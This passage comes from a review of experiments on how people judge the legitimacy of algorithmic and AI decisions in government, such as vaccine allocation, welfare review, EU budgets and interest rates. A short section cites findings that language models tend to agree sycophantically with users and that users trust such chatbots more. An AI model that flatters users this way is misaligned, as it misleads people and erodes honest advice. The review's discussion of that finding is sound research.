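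Who drew up the plan made almost no difference. Lünich and Kieslich had expected trust to reduce the effect of an unwelcome choice, but people who trusted the algorithm or the commission marked down the prisoners' plan as much as people who did not. They also report that the choice had the same effect whether the algorithm or the commission made it. That conclusion is less certain, because their published model for this comparison assumes that the two effects are equal, and they show only that this assumption fits the data well.

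Each extra point of trust in AI systems went with 0.67 points more agreement that computer systems were, in general, a good way to distribute vaccines. But trust in the particular decision-maker had no detectable link with how legitimate people found its plan. A pollster who asked about the idea in advance would have found that the algorithm's main supporters were people who trusted AI, but would not have learned who would accept its decision.

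The figure of 0.66 may understate how much people's own preferences matter, because Lünich and Kieslich classified plans by which group the sample as a whole liked more, not by what each respondent wanted. Someone who wanted prisoners vaccinated first, perhaps because infection risk is high in prisons, was counted as reading an unwelcome plan when they read the one they preferred.

The scenarios also gave no reasons for either choice, and some respondents may have suspected a faulty program. A recent example was an algorithm in Bavaria that assigned vaccination appointments by age. It gave people under 80 in the priority group a random value between 80 and 100, so most of them came ahead of actual 80-year-olds.

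*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) reports an experiment in which American Facebook users saw decisions about which posts to remove. The researchers varied whether paid contractors, an algorithm, experts or a jury of users had made the decisions. Whether people agreed with a decision affected how legitimate they thought it was more than who had made it, although they saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms. The researchers could randomly assign the decision-maker but not people's agreement, so a favorable view of Facebook may have made some people more likely both to agree with its decisions and to see them as legitimate.

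### What legitimacy scales measure

Lünich and Kieslich measured legitimacy by averaging people's responses to four statements: that they accepted the decision, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it. The agreement and satisfaction statements mostly measure whether people like the decision. Any decision that people disagree with will therefore score lower on legitimacy, even if they fully accept the decision-maker's right to make it.

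If the choice of prisoners lowered agreement and satisfaction by 1 point each, but acceptance and recognition by only 0.32 each, the average of the four would fall by 0.66, about twice the fall in acceptance.

Lünich and Kieslich checked whether the four statements were related to one another in the same way in all four versions of the scenario. The results imply that acceptance fell by about as much as agreement did, so leaving out the agreement statement would probably have changed the total very little.

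This does not show that the scale is valid, because respondents may have used all four statements to say whether they approved. Respondents who "accept" a plan in an online survey don't have to commit to anything. The statements came from Starke and Lünich's experiment on the EU budget, so its results call for similar caution.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, instead asked respondents to rate a single statement, "This decision is legitimate", on a slider from −100 to +100. This avoids mentioning agreement but leaves people to work out what "legitimate" means. Some may take it to mean lawful and others correct, and those who take it to mean correct are still rating whether they agree. In another paper, *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin acknowledge that people may have understood the word differently.

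Tyler defines legitimacy more strictly, as a sense of obligation to comply with an authority "irrespective of the personal gains". To measure this, researchers could ask people who wanted teachers vaccinated first whether the algorithm had the right to decide, whether clinics should follow its plan, and whether they would support a campaign to overturn it. Respondents could then show losers' consent by saying the plan was wrong but binding. On Lünich and Kieslich's scale, someone who fully accepted and recognised a plan they hated would get the same middling score as someone with no strong feelings about any of it.

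### When the method outweighs the result

Martin and Waldman ran nine online surveys about companies' decisions, with between 384 and 538 Americans in each. Every respondent rated 20 to 30 short cases, such as whether a grocery store hired an applicant or an insurer paid a claim. The cases varied in whether the person affected did well, whether that person could appeal to a review board, and what information the program used. These are the average ratings, rounded to whole numbers:

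| What respondents read | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 33 | −4 |
| Outcome and a right to appeal | 36 | 18 |
| Outcome, with race among the factors used | −34 | −44 |
| Outcome, race and a right to appeal | −25 | −33 |

A right to appeal closed about half the gap in perceived legitimacy between good and bad outcomes. It made no clear difference when the outcome was good, perhaps because people value an appeal mainly as a chance to change the result.

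When the program had used race, a good outcome scored 30 points lower than a bad outcome did when the description didn't mention race. When no outcome was mentioned, using the day of the week also produced a negative rating (−22), so people seem to object to arbitrary reasons as well as discriminatory ones. An appeal raised ratings slightly when the program had used the day of the week, but made no significant difference when it had used race. These results are hard to explain if people care only about what is decided.

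One of the nine surveys described human decisions instead of algorithmic ones. In that survey, a bad outcome lowered legitimacy by 13 points and using race lowered it by 40. In the matching survey on algorithms, the drops were 15 and 42 points. The penalty for a bad outcome was smaller in both surveys than in the table, probably because many of the cases also mentioned race or the day of the week, which dominated people's judgements.

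An earlier experiment found that people's own results mattered more than discrimination did. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers read about a new algorithm for awarding a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay better. Some saw an error rate of about 6 per cent for every group. Others saw error rates of about 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women, with large differences by race and age too.

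Wang and colleagues then asked for each worker's ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could check their record, and randomly told them that they had passed or failed. The researchers explained afterwards that the results were random. Failing lowered workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, whereas learning that it was less accurate for some groups lowered them by 0.40. On these estimates, someone who passed under the biased algorithm would rate it about 0.6 points fairer than someone who failed under the unbiased one.

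Overall, it made no difference whether the company published details of the algorithm, whether the program used machine learning or rules written by experts, or whether staff reviewed its decisions. But publishing details made people react more negatively to unequal error rates, possibly because openness led them to expect a fairer system. The researchers suggest that workers may not have believed the descriptions of the algorithm or understood why they mattered.

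Wang's workers thought they had won or lost something, while Martin and Waldman's respondents were judging what happened to strangers. Martin and Waldman also made the unfairness more obvious by telling respondents outright that the program had used race. A table of error rates is harder to interpret because it doesn't show whether the errors helped or harmed the groups. People may tolerate an ambiguous bias when they benefit from the result but condemn blatant discrimination when they have nothing at stake. Neither experiment shows how people would judge a blatantly discriminatory algorithm that had just decided in their favour.

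### Separating good decisions from welcome ones

Some of these apparent effects of favourability may be effects of quality, which matters more to Irena, who wants accurate tax decisions, than to Vera, who wants tax cuts. In one of Martin and Waldman's cases, the bad outcome was that a music app suggested songs "totally different" from those the user liked, which means the app wasn't working. But a store that turns down an applicant may have made the right decision.

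The gap between good and bad outcomes was about 60 points for advertising and music but only 27 for hiring and insurance. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect computers to get unimportant decisions right and react badly when computers get them wrong. If so, much of the 60-point gap reflects disappointment with the program's performance.

Wang's fairness scale has a similar problem. It included statements that the process "will make mistakes" and would lead to "great hiring decisions". Workers who believed they deserved the qualification but failed had some reason to conclude that the algorithm was inaccurate. This can't fully explain the lower ratings, because workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they failed. But some of them may have expected to fail because they thought the algorithm was biased. One participant, a woman over 54, wrote that the system gave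 her at least two disadvantages.

To isolate the effect of quality, Waldman and Martin varied the error rates of government decisions. They asked 294 people to rate decisions by algorithms and 305 to rate decisions by humans, on matters ranging from which potholes to fix to which prisoners to release on parole. The average rating for algorithms fell from 18 when 10 per cent of decisions were wrong to −26 when half were. Each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered ratings by about 11 points for algorithms and about 15 for humans.

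Human oversight also made a large difference. An algorithm with a professional overseer scored about 34 points higher than one that nobody oversaw and that citizens did not know about. Lowering the error rate by about 30 percentage points would have raised the score by the same amount. The cases stated the error rate separately, so this is some evidence that people value oversight for its own sake, although respondents may have assumed that the overseer would catch some of the mistakes.

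These results suggest that many people share Irena's concern for accuracy. But an error rate requires a right answer, and there is no agreed right answer for questions such as tax rates. In such cases, researchers can state an error rate only if they declare an answer right, as Waldman and Martin did when they told respondents that the "wrong" schools had received the money.

### Acting on a verdict without trusting the AI

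Political agreement can make people more willing to use an AI's findings without clearly improving their opinion of the AI. In *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions*, Liu and Moore (2022) ran two online experiments, with 202 and 302 people. Participants read that a reliable AI had found a suspicious pattern in somebody's decisions. In one scenario, a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, a judge was unusually likely to rule against companies in pollution cases. Participants then rated whether the person should be investigated, whether they trusted the AI's judgement and whether the AI was fair.

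In both experiments, people were more willing to have someone investigated when the finding suited their politics. The effect was clear and similar in size in both, and people's general attitudes to AI did not explain it. Whether the finding suited their politics had no clear effect on trust or fairness.

If this split is real, popular decisions may not earn an AI much authority. Politicians could cite its findings against their opponents one week and dismiss its findings against their own side the next, without ever believing it had the right to settle anything. A government that hoped to build acceptance for an AI by starting with popular decisions might be disappointed. But an unwelcome decision might also do little damage to trust. Researchers who asked only about trust could miss how much people's willingness to act depends on what the AI has decided.

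The evidence for a split between willingness to investigate and trust is weaker than the two experiments' agreement suggests. In the second experiment, the estimated effect was 0.28 standardised units on willingness and 0.14 on trust, but the margin of error for trust was wide enough to include 0.28. The sample also leaned left, and the effect was stronger among left-wing participants, so the findings are weaker evidence about conservatives.

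The question about investigation may also have measured something other than people's view of the AI. Someone could believe both findings equally but see no need to investigate the judge, because they don't think ruling against polluters is misconduct. That could explain why their trust in the AI stayed the same. The AI's role was also limited, since it only flagged people for humans to investigate.

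In Lünich and Kieslich's study, trust in the decision-maker was unrelated to how legitimate people found its vaccine plan, which offers some support for the split. However, the workers in Wang's study thought the algorithm was fairer when it passed them. Perhaps a personal gain or loss changes people's view of the decision-maker more easily than a political one does.

Research on chatbots gives another reason for doubt. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that users trust and prefer sycophantic chatbots, which tend to endorse whatever their users believe. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot that agreed or stayed neutral affected people's trust in it more than their view of how well it communicated. Repeated agreement in conversation might build trust in a way that a single verdict about a stranger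 does not.

Such agreement is common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that, across 10,019 conversations, an ordinary language model was more likely to agree than to disagree with people in all 30 tasks. A chatbot can agree with both Vera and someone who wants higher taxes because it talks to them separately, but an AI that set tax rates would have to give everyone the same answer. If people came to trust it through private conversations in which it agreed with them, many would be surprised by its decisions.

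### From individual cases to laws

These experiments used the idea of a good outcome in very different ways:

| Experiment | What made an outcome good |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The respondent passed |
| Martin and Waldman | A stranger did well |
| Waldman and Martin | Few decisions were wrong |
| Lünich and Kieslich | A popular group came first |
| Liu and Moore | The finding suited the respondent's politics |

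The last two studies are most relevant to people who would support an AI because of its policies. Both found that people care about the content of a decision even when they have nothing personal to gain from it. In real politics, principle and self-interest would usually be mixed, since a tax cut might both suit a voter's principles and save them money. Researchers could separate the two motives by describing an AI whose tax policy matched respondents' politics but would cost some of them money.

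None of the experiments concerned an AI that makes laws. The vaccine plan comes closest, because it ranked whole groups of people and depended on a value judgement, but it was temporary. A tax system or criminal code would affect people for years, so the content of decisions could matter more than it did in the experiments. People could also care more about who decides, because giving an AI the power to legislate is a much bigger step than letting it schedule vaccinations.

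Only Wang's participants believed that an algorithm had decided something about them. The others were judging hypothetical cases, and the Swedish experiments on human decisions suggest that hypothetical questions exaggerate how much people mind losing. In real disputes, however, objections to the result are hard to separate from objections to the method. When Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm to distribute its first vaccines in December 2020, the algorithm gave priority to only a few frontline doctors, and junior doctors protested. According to reports cited by Lünich and Kieslich, the formula gave weight to age and ignored contact with COVID-19 patients, so the doctors had reason to object to both the formula and the list it produced.

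*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tests a way to help people accept decisions they disagree with. An AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display shows them alongside the predicted support for different policies. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and reported more trust. Because nobody got the decision they wanted, the experiment can't show whether the display's effect is large enough to make up for a decision going against someone. The AI also had no authority over anyone, so participants may have been responding to other people's experiences, not to the AI.

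## Does support for AI depend on which humans it would replace and what it is meant to achieve?

Support for AI authority depends partly on which humans an AI would replace, and people on the left and right favour it for different purposes. Americans are more willing to let an AI set interest rates when they think of the human in charge as the other party's appointee. Researchers have varied the human alternative and looked at different purposes, but no published experiment seems to have told people what an AI would decide in government and then asked them whether it should have the power.

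### Interest rates and the other party's appointee

For *Ad Machina* (2025), DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 on whether they would support letting an AI set the US Federal Reserve's base interest rate, which affects what Americans pay on their mortgages and earn on their savings. They expected people to prefer an official from their own party to an AI, but to become more favourable to the AI when the other party was in control, because an AI seems less partisan than an opponent. Similarly, in the tax example, an AI at 5 attracts low-tax voters when the government is at 7 and high-tax voters when the government is at 3.

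The effect of an official's party on support for AI is hard to isolate, because a real change of party usually brings a new official with new policies. But Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had been appointed to that post by Donald Trump, a Republican, and reappointed by Joe Biden, a Democrat. The researchers could therefore truthfully tell some respondents about Trump's appointment and others about Biden's, while keeping Powell's record, the Fed's procedures and the proposed AI the same. Respondents who read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell were more supportive of the AI.

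Some people would not change their view of Powell whatever they read. For example, a Democrat may already know that both presidents chose him, or may skip the sentence. Simply comparing the two groups therefore understates how much a change of perception matters. The *complier average causal effect* estimates the effect only for compliers, the people whose perception the message changes.

Suppose support for the AI is 4 percentage points higher among people who read about the other party's president, and the message makes 20 per cent of people see Powell as the other party's appointee when they otherwise would not. If the message affects support only by changing how people see Powell, these 20 per cent account for the whole difference, so their support must have risen by 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points.

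The estimate is too high if the message also works in other ways. Reading Trump's name might make a Democrat keener on AI without changing their view of Powell. If the message added 1 point among the 80 per cent who are not compliers, the true effect on compliers would be 16 points. Compliers may also be unusual, since people who follow the Fed closely are less likely to change their view of its chair after reading one sentence.

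DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see Powell as the other party's appointee raises support for the AI by "over 45%". The abstract does not specify whether this is a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If 20 per cent of the people whose view of Powell changed would otherwise have backed the AI, a relative rise of 45 per cent would bring support among them to 29 per cent, and a rise of 45 percentage points would bring it to 65 per cent. A conference abstract on the same survey, by DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern, gives the increase as 35 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. That would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 64th percentile, a moderate effect that makes the percentage-point reading unlikely. The figure does not mean that 45 per cent of Americans would let an AI set interest rates.

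The result is still strong evidence that support for AI depends on the human alternative, because the AI never changed. It also rules out a purely procedural explanation, since someone who opposed political appointees setting interest rates would object to Powell whichever president the message named.

There are other possible explanations. A Democrat might expect a Trump appointee to set the wrong rates or to be less competent, or might dislike the other party holding power, whatever happens to interest rates. The delegation model has no term for that dislike, because v covers only how much a voter minds rule by an AI, and a voter may mind rule by particular humans just as much. The comparison also can't show whether the other party's name raised support for the AI or their own party's name lowered it.

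The experiment showed that voters do take sides on central banks' interest rate decisions, which had been in doubt because they might find the subject too complicated. Perhaps people who know little about monetary policy rely on the party label because they have no other information.

Researchers can't repeat the experiment with the current chair, Kevin Warsh, because no truthful message could present him as a Democrat's choice. Jacobin's *The Era of Central Bank Independence Is Coming to an End* (2026) describes his confirmation as a significant step towards Trump's movement controlling the Fed. If the 2024 result holds, Democrats should now be more willing than before to let an AI set interest rates, and Republicans less willing. A new survey could check this, but it couldn't separate the effect of Warsh's party from the effect of his decisions.

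### Israel during the fight over the courts

Opponents of a government might also turn to AI in a constitutional crisis. The right-wing coalition that took office in Israel after the November 2022 election proposed to weaken the judiciary and give itself more power, which led to waves of protest. Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024), in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis between 3 and 5 April 2023. They compared right-wing respondents with a combined group of centrists and left-wingers, most of whom opposed the government. These are the average answers:

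| | Centre-left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Support for using AI in government decisions (1–6) | 3.14 | 2.85 |
| Perceived legitimacy of using AI this way (1–6) | 3.51 | 3.27 |
| Warmth towards AI (0–100) | 58 | 50 |
| Warmth towards the government (0–100) | 12 | 49 |
| Fear of harm from AI's decisions (1–6) | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| Fear of harm from the government's decisions (1–6) | 4.58 | 3.42 |

Average support was 0.29 points higher among centre-left respondents than among right-wing ones, a little under a third of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen centre-left respondent would be more supportive than a randomly chosen right-wing one only about 58 per cent of the time. Both groups' averages were below 3.5, the midpoint of the scale.

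Centre-left respondents feared the government's decisions much more than an AI's, while right-wing respondents feared both about equally. This fits the idea that people accept AI to escape humans they distrust. But the two groups differed by 37 points in their warmth towards the government and only slightly in their support for AI, so hostility to a government doesn't seem to lead readily to support for AI.

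The factors associated with support within each group are also ambiguous. Centre-left respondents who felt able to influence politics were slightly less supportive of AI, by 0.08 points for each extra point on a six-point scale. People who see no other way to restrain a government may be more open to AI. Centre-left respondents who thought AI useful or felt warmly towards it were more supportive. On the right, support was higher among secular people and those who believed that other Israelis approved of AI in government. But neither warmth towards the government nor fear of its decisions was a significant predictor in either group. Among centre-left respondents, this may be because nearly everyone disliked the government, leaving little variation to study.

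In both groups, people who considered AI more legitimate were more supportive of using it. Each extra point on the legitimacy scale was associated with 0.29 points more support on the centre-left and 0.39 on the right. This may be weak evidence about causes, because the scale measured whether people thought an AI-based process would be fair, and people who like AI for any reason will tend to think so.

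A survey like this can't show why the centre-left was keener, because at least two explanations predict the same gap. Gur and colleagues expected left-wing people to be more open to innovation in general, and centre-left respondents were indeed slightly more willing to adopt new technology. The researchers also suggested that opponents of the reform might want to limit the government's power "even by an unknown mechanism such as AI". A survey under a left-wing government could help distinguish these explanations. The centre-left should still be keener on AI if openness is the reason, but the right should be keener if the reason is hostility to the government.

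The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they examined many measures. They planned for 29 predictors in each group, so about three would look significant by chance even if none of them mattered. The link with legitimacy is too strong to be such a fluke, but the link with feeling able to influence politics might be one.

Most of the questions also described AI as an aid or tool for governing rather than as having authority itself, though the difference can be small in practice. Gur and colleagues cite a Polish system that recommends how to allocate resources to increase employment. Officials question fewer than 1 per cent of its recommendations.

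Polls from other countries give mixed support to the idea that people turn to AI when their opponents govern. Right-leaning Britons were keener on AI authority than left-leaning ones in November 2024, under a Labour government. But young American conservatives were much keener than liberals in autumn 2025, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, so being out of power can't explain their answers.

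Distrust of the people AI would replace can increase support for AI even when political parties are not involved. According to research that Gur and colleagues review, people in more corrupt countries are more willing to let AI make decisions, and people became more supportive of using AI to allocate medical care after reading about racial and economic inequality in health.

### Officials of one's own race

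If people worry about biased officials, members of groups that officials have treated badly might prefer a machine. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in October 2020 with a preregistered conjoint experiment on 970 US adults. Respondents imagined that they had applied for welfare and that a reviewer would check whether they were eligible and had completed the form. They chose one reviewer from each of three pairs. The reviewers were algorithms or human officials with anywhere from less than one year to six years of training, and the humans also had a randomly assigned race and gender.

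Overall, people were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a government official than an algorithm. Black respondents were more than 10 points more likely to choose a Black official than other officials, while white respondents showed no preference for officials of their own race.

Black respondents clearly preferred a Black official to an algorithm, but had no clear preference between the algorithm and an official of another race. Gaozhao and colleagues had predicted that they would prefer the algorithm in the second case, but found no evidence for this. Officials from another group seem to lose the usual human advantage, but not by enough to make people prefer the algorithm. The study had fairly few Black respondents, so it could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

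Women were more likely to choose a female official over a male one, but an official's gender made little difference when the alternative was an algorithm.

The experiment can't show whether Black respondents expected a Black official to approve more applications, make fewer mistakes or treat them with more respect, because the scenario did not say how any reviewer would decide. Gaozhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may depend on whether the decision goes in their favour. Respondents did rate how they expected the reviewers to perform, and the odds of their thinking a reviewer likely to "apply equity" were 38 per cent higher for officials than for algorithms. They expected algorithms to be no more consistent than humans, even though supporters of AI often praise its consistency.

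Training mattered more than whether the reviewer was human. People were about 30 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer with five or six years of training than one with less than a year, so they would usually prefer a well-trained algorithm to a novice official. Like Irena, most people in this experiment seem to want accurate decisions, at least for a task as routine as checking a form.

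Policing may be different, because Black Americans have more reason to fear individual officers. Gaozhao and colleagues cite Miller and Keiser's experiment on traffic tickets, in which Black but not white citizens tended to see automated enforcement as better than police officers.

### Fairness for the left, efficiency for the right

Support for an AI depends on its purpose as well as the people it would replace. *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?* (Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) combined 2019 and 2020 surveys of 16,911 people in Canada and 15 European countries. Respondents were told that an algorithm might replace a human in deciding, for example, whose taxes to audit or which small businesses should get a government loan. They then said whether each of eight reasons for doing this was acceptable.

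Five of the eight reasons concerned efficiency, such as making better use of government money. The other three concerned fairness, such as preventing officials' biases from influencing decisions. The most popular reason was reducing fraud against the government, which 64 per cent accepted, and the least popular was making decisions faster, at 47 per cent. Nineteen per cent of people accepted all eight reasons, and another 19 per cent accepted none.

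Right-wing respondents accepted more of the efficiency reasons, and left-wing respondents accepted more of the fairness reasons. Position on the left-right scale made no detectable difference across all eight reasons combined. A pollster who asked only whether people accept algorithms in government could therefore wrongly conclude that ideology doesn't matter.

People with anti-elite views were less likely to accept the fairness reasons. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that populists may care less about fairness, particularly towards minorities. Another possibility is that people who distrust elites don't believe a government that promises to be fair.

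An AI's purpose gives people some idea of what it will decide, even though a purpose is not a policy. An AI meant to reduce fraud will probably reject more claims. One meant to remove officials' biases may approve more applications from groups that officials used to turn down. Right-wing respondents might therefore expect a cheaper state, and left-wing respondents a more equal one. Or they may disagree about what makes a government good, without expecting any particular group to gain.

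The survey can't separate these explanations because it didn't mention winners or losers. People can also find a reason acceptable without supporting the system. Vera might agree that cutting fraud is a good reason to use an algorithm but oppose one that she expects to raise her taxes.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that politicians could adapt their message to each group's priorities. A government might present the same tax AI to the right as a way to save money and to the left as a way to end favouritism. Both sides could then support it while expecting incompatible decisions, and at least one of them would be disappointed.

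### An AI with known politics

The four studies vary a good deal in strength and in how much power the AI would have:

| Study | What differed | Random assignment? | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and colleagues | Which party's president the message named | Yes | Sets policy for the whole country |
| Gur and colleagues | Whether respondents were on the government's side | No | Mostly helps humans to decide |
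| Gaozhao and colleagues | Type of reviewer, race, gender and training | Yes | Checks individual applications |
| Sidhu and colleagues | The reason for using algorithms | No, everyone rated all eight | Decides individual cases |

In all of these studies, respondents had to guess what the AI would do. Even the Federal Reserve experiment shows only that respondents found the AI more attractive when the alternative became less attractive.

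Some recent experiments do disclose an AI's political views, but only in conversation, not in government. In *Artificial Ideologies*, a conference paper from August 2026, 483 people talked to an AI assistant that either shared their views on politics, race or gender or presented itself as neutral. The paper reports that people considered the assistant more objective when it agreed with them. People who considered it more objective were more willing to give it authority to make decisions, and perceived objectivity accounted for the whole link between agreement and willingness.

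This complicates the idea that AI appeals to people because it seems non-partisan. Like Tomas, a voter may sincerely say that an AI should govern because it is objective, but think it objective because it agrees with them, and so behave like Vera. The evidence that agreement makes an AI seem objective, which then increases support for it, is weaker than the evidence that agreement matters. The researcher could randomly assign the assistant's views but not how objective people thought it was, and people who liked the assistant may have rated it highly on everything.

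Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found that 1,000 participants considered AI models more trustworthy and competent when the models shared their opinions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. An AI can therefore quickly lose its reputation for neutrality, so politicians who oppose an AI in government would have a reason to accuse it of bias.

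Liu and Moore's earlier analysis of two experiments found that political agreement had no clear effect on people's trust in an AI's verdicts. Their 2025 paper, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, adds a third experiment, which measured about 300 people's opinions on the specific issues involved. They conclude that how much people trust the AI and how fair they think it is also depend on whether its verdict fits their politics. This makes it less likely that people readily use an AI's convenient findings without thinking better of it.

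### Agreeing with an AI's decisions or its reasons

People may also care why an AI decides as it does. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, varied an AI adviser's decisions and reasons separately. They first measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for work. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the three advisers might reply as follows:

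- One recommended the party because being there shows that you care.
- Another also recommended the party, but because it would be good for your reputation.
- The third recommended staying at home, because you can look after a friendship better if you don't exhaust yourself.

When participants chose whom to ask for advice, 40 per cent of their choices went to the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 31 per cent to the one that matched them on both, and 29 per cent to the one that matched only on the decision. They no longer had a clear favourite when they considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. The balance between the two advisers that shared their values shifted by about 13 points towards the one that also matched their decisions.

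Participants were also more reluctant to use any adviser when it had more power. For the same six tasks, they rejected all three as consultants in 12 per cent of choices and refused to let any of them act in 38 per cent. This resembles the lower support that pollsters find when an AI would decide alone. People may like an AI's advice because they agree with it, but still be unwilling to give it power.

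Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred decision from their values instead of asking. Someone who values friendship may still want to stay at home, so the adviser with the "opposite" recommendation sometimes gave people the answer they wanted. Participants had also read the advisers' replies to the dilemmas but had to guess how the advisers would handle the new tasks. The shift between the two stages may therefore reflect what people knew about the advisers as well as how much power the AI would have.

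A version of the Federal Reserve experiment could fill the gap in the evidence about government. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to read that the AI would raise or cut interest rates, and separately vary what they read about the human chair's party and plans. If the chair's party still affected support for the AI when both would set the same rate, some people would be supporting the AI simply to keep their opponents out of power.

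## Which procedures do people demand whatever the AI decides?

People most consistently demand that humans keep the final say. They think worse of an AI that decides alone even when it makes the same decision as the politicians, so their support doesn't depend only on what they expect it to decide. They also want reasons for decisions and a chance to state their case. But people can want human control for practical reasons rather than on principle. Vera might want parliament to have a veto in case the AI raises taxes, and Irena might want one in case its forecasts are wrong.

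### One budget, three decision-makers

Starke and Lünich's experiment on the EU budget comes close to varying only the decision-maker. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read a short text about how the EU distributes its annual budget. In one version, politicians in the EU institutions decided. In another, an AI decided alone. In the third, an AI made suggestions and politicians made the final decision.

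All respondents saw the same pie chart of spending by policy area, so nobody could prefer the politicians for spending more on research or less on farming. In the AI versions, respondents also read that the system used all available data to deliver "optimal results", but they were not told what counted as optimal. The table shows how far ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians deciding alone.

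| What respondents rated | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput) | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals (output) | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Acceptance of the budget and agreement with it (output) | −0.35 | No clear difference |

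The AI deciding alone scored lowest on all three kinds of legitimacy. The mixed arrangement matched politicians deciding alone on process and results, but people thought it gave citizens less influence. They saw little citizen influence in the existing system either, giving politicians deciding alone an average of 1.90 out of 5 for input legitimacy.

People agreed less with the same division of the money when an AI had chosen it, although Starke and Lünich had predicted that people would rate the AI's results above the politicians'. In the Swedish experiments, people judged a process partly by its result, whereas for the Germans in this experiment, who made the decision affected how they judged the result.

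This gap looks like v, the delegation model's term for a voter's dislike of AI rule whatever the AI decides, but it may also reflect expectations about decisions the pie chart didn't show. Two decision-makers could give transport the same share and build different railways, and respondents may have expected the AI to choose worse ones. They may also have worried about next year's budget, which the text didn't mention.

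Some respondents also seem to have doubted that the AI acted alone. Respondents rated the role of politicians in that version at 2.63 on a five-point scale, well above the minimum, so a more explicit description might have produced a larger gap. The panel was not representative of the German public, since about 59 per cent of respondents had a tertiary education.

### How much power people will share

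People's ideas about democracy seem to matter only when an AI would replace politicians. König asked 1,115 Germans from a representative online panel about six uses of AI. Two were administrative tasks, two were helping ministries or members of parliament decide, and the last two were making decisions in politicians' place and standing for election. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint of the five-point scale. Support for the last two was very low, though about 10 per cent of respondents rated them 3 or higher.

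König also measured how far people endorsed five ideas of democracy:

- The liberal-democratic idea values a variety of opinions and continuing opportunities to challenge decisions.
- The technocratic idea is that experts should find the best policies.
- The populist idea is that politics should carry out the single true will of the people.
- The post-democratic idea is that professional politicians should get on with governing and not bother citizens.
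- The majoritarian-relativist idea is that all opinions are equally valid and government should follow them as closely as possible.

People's ideas of democracy made little difference to their support for AI in administration or as an aid to politicians. The main predictor was how optimistic they were about AI in general. But optimism was less than half as strongly linked to support for replacing politicians with AI. People with liberal-democratic or populist views were less supportive of replacement, and those with post-democratic or majoritarian-relativist views were more supportive. Technocratic views made no difference, perhaps because people who want experts in charge are thinking of human experts.

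This suggests that people judge a minor role for AI by whether the technology works, but also consider who ought to rule when the role is major. Reasoning like Vera's doesn't easily explain this, because liberal democrats don't share a tax policy that an AI might threaten. Still, König's survey was correlational, and its predictors together explained only 16 per cent of the variation in support for replacing politicians, compared with 41 per cent for administration. The link with liberal-democratic views was also no longer statistically significant when König combined all six uses into one measure.

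Many people who reject rule by AI would still give it some formal weight. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of people in the UK. More than 60 per cent of the sample would approve of giving politicians 75 per cent of the weight in a decision and AI 25 per cent, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026).

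A quarter of the weight could give an AI a lot of power. Suppose the AI held 25 votes in a parliament of 100 and politicians held the other 75. If the politicians all agreed, they could always outvote the AI. If they were divided, the AI would need only 26 of their votes to pass a law, while politicians it opposed would need 51 of the 75. The AI would therefore usually decide closely contested issues. People who approved of the arrangement may have been thinking of advice that politicians take seriously rather than a voting bloc.

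That would fit the rest of what Haesevoets and colleagues found. Their respondents preferred AI to advise politicians, citizens or experts instead of deciding by itself, and wanted it to have considerably less weight than any of these groups. They thought whatever legitimacy AI added came more from its results than from participation or process. They also considered AI more suitable for decisions that involve little ideology. People may think such decisions are technical and don't need a politician, or they may have less to lose if the AI gets them wrong.

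### Reasons and hearings

Americans want people to have some say when an algorithm makes decisions about them. Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, ran a conjoint experiment in which 1,213 US adults each judged five proposals to use an algorithm in a government programme. The proposals varied at random in nine ways, including the policy area and the algorithm's accuracy. People found a proposal more acceptable if the government would notify those affected, explain its decisions, offer a hearing and keep a human involved.

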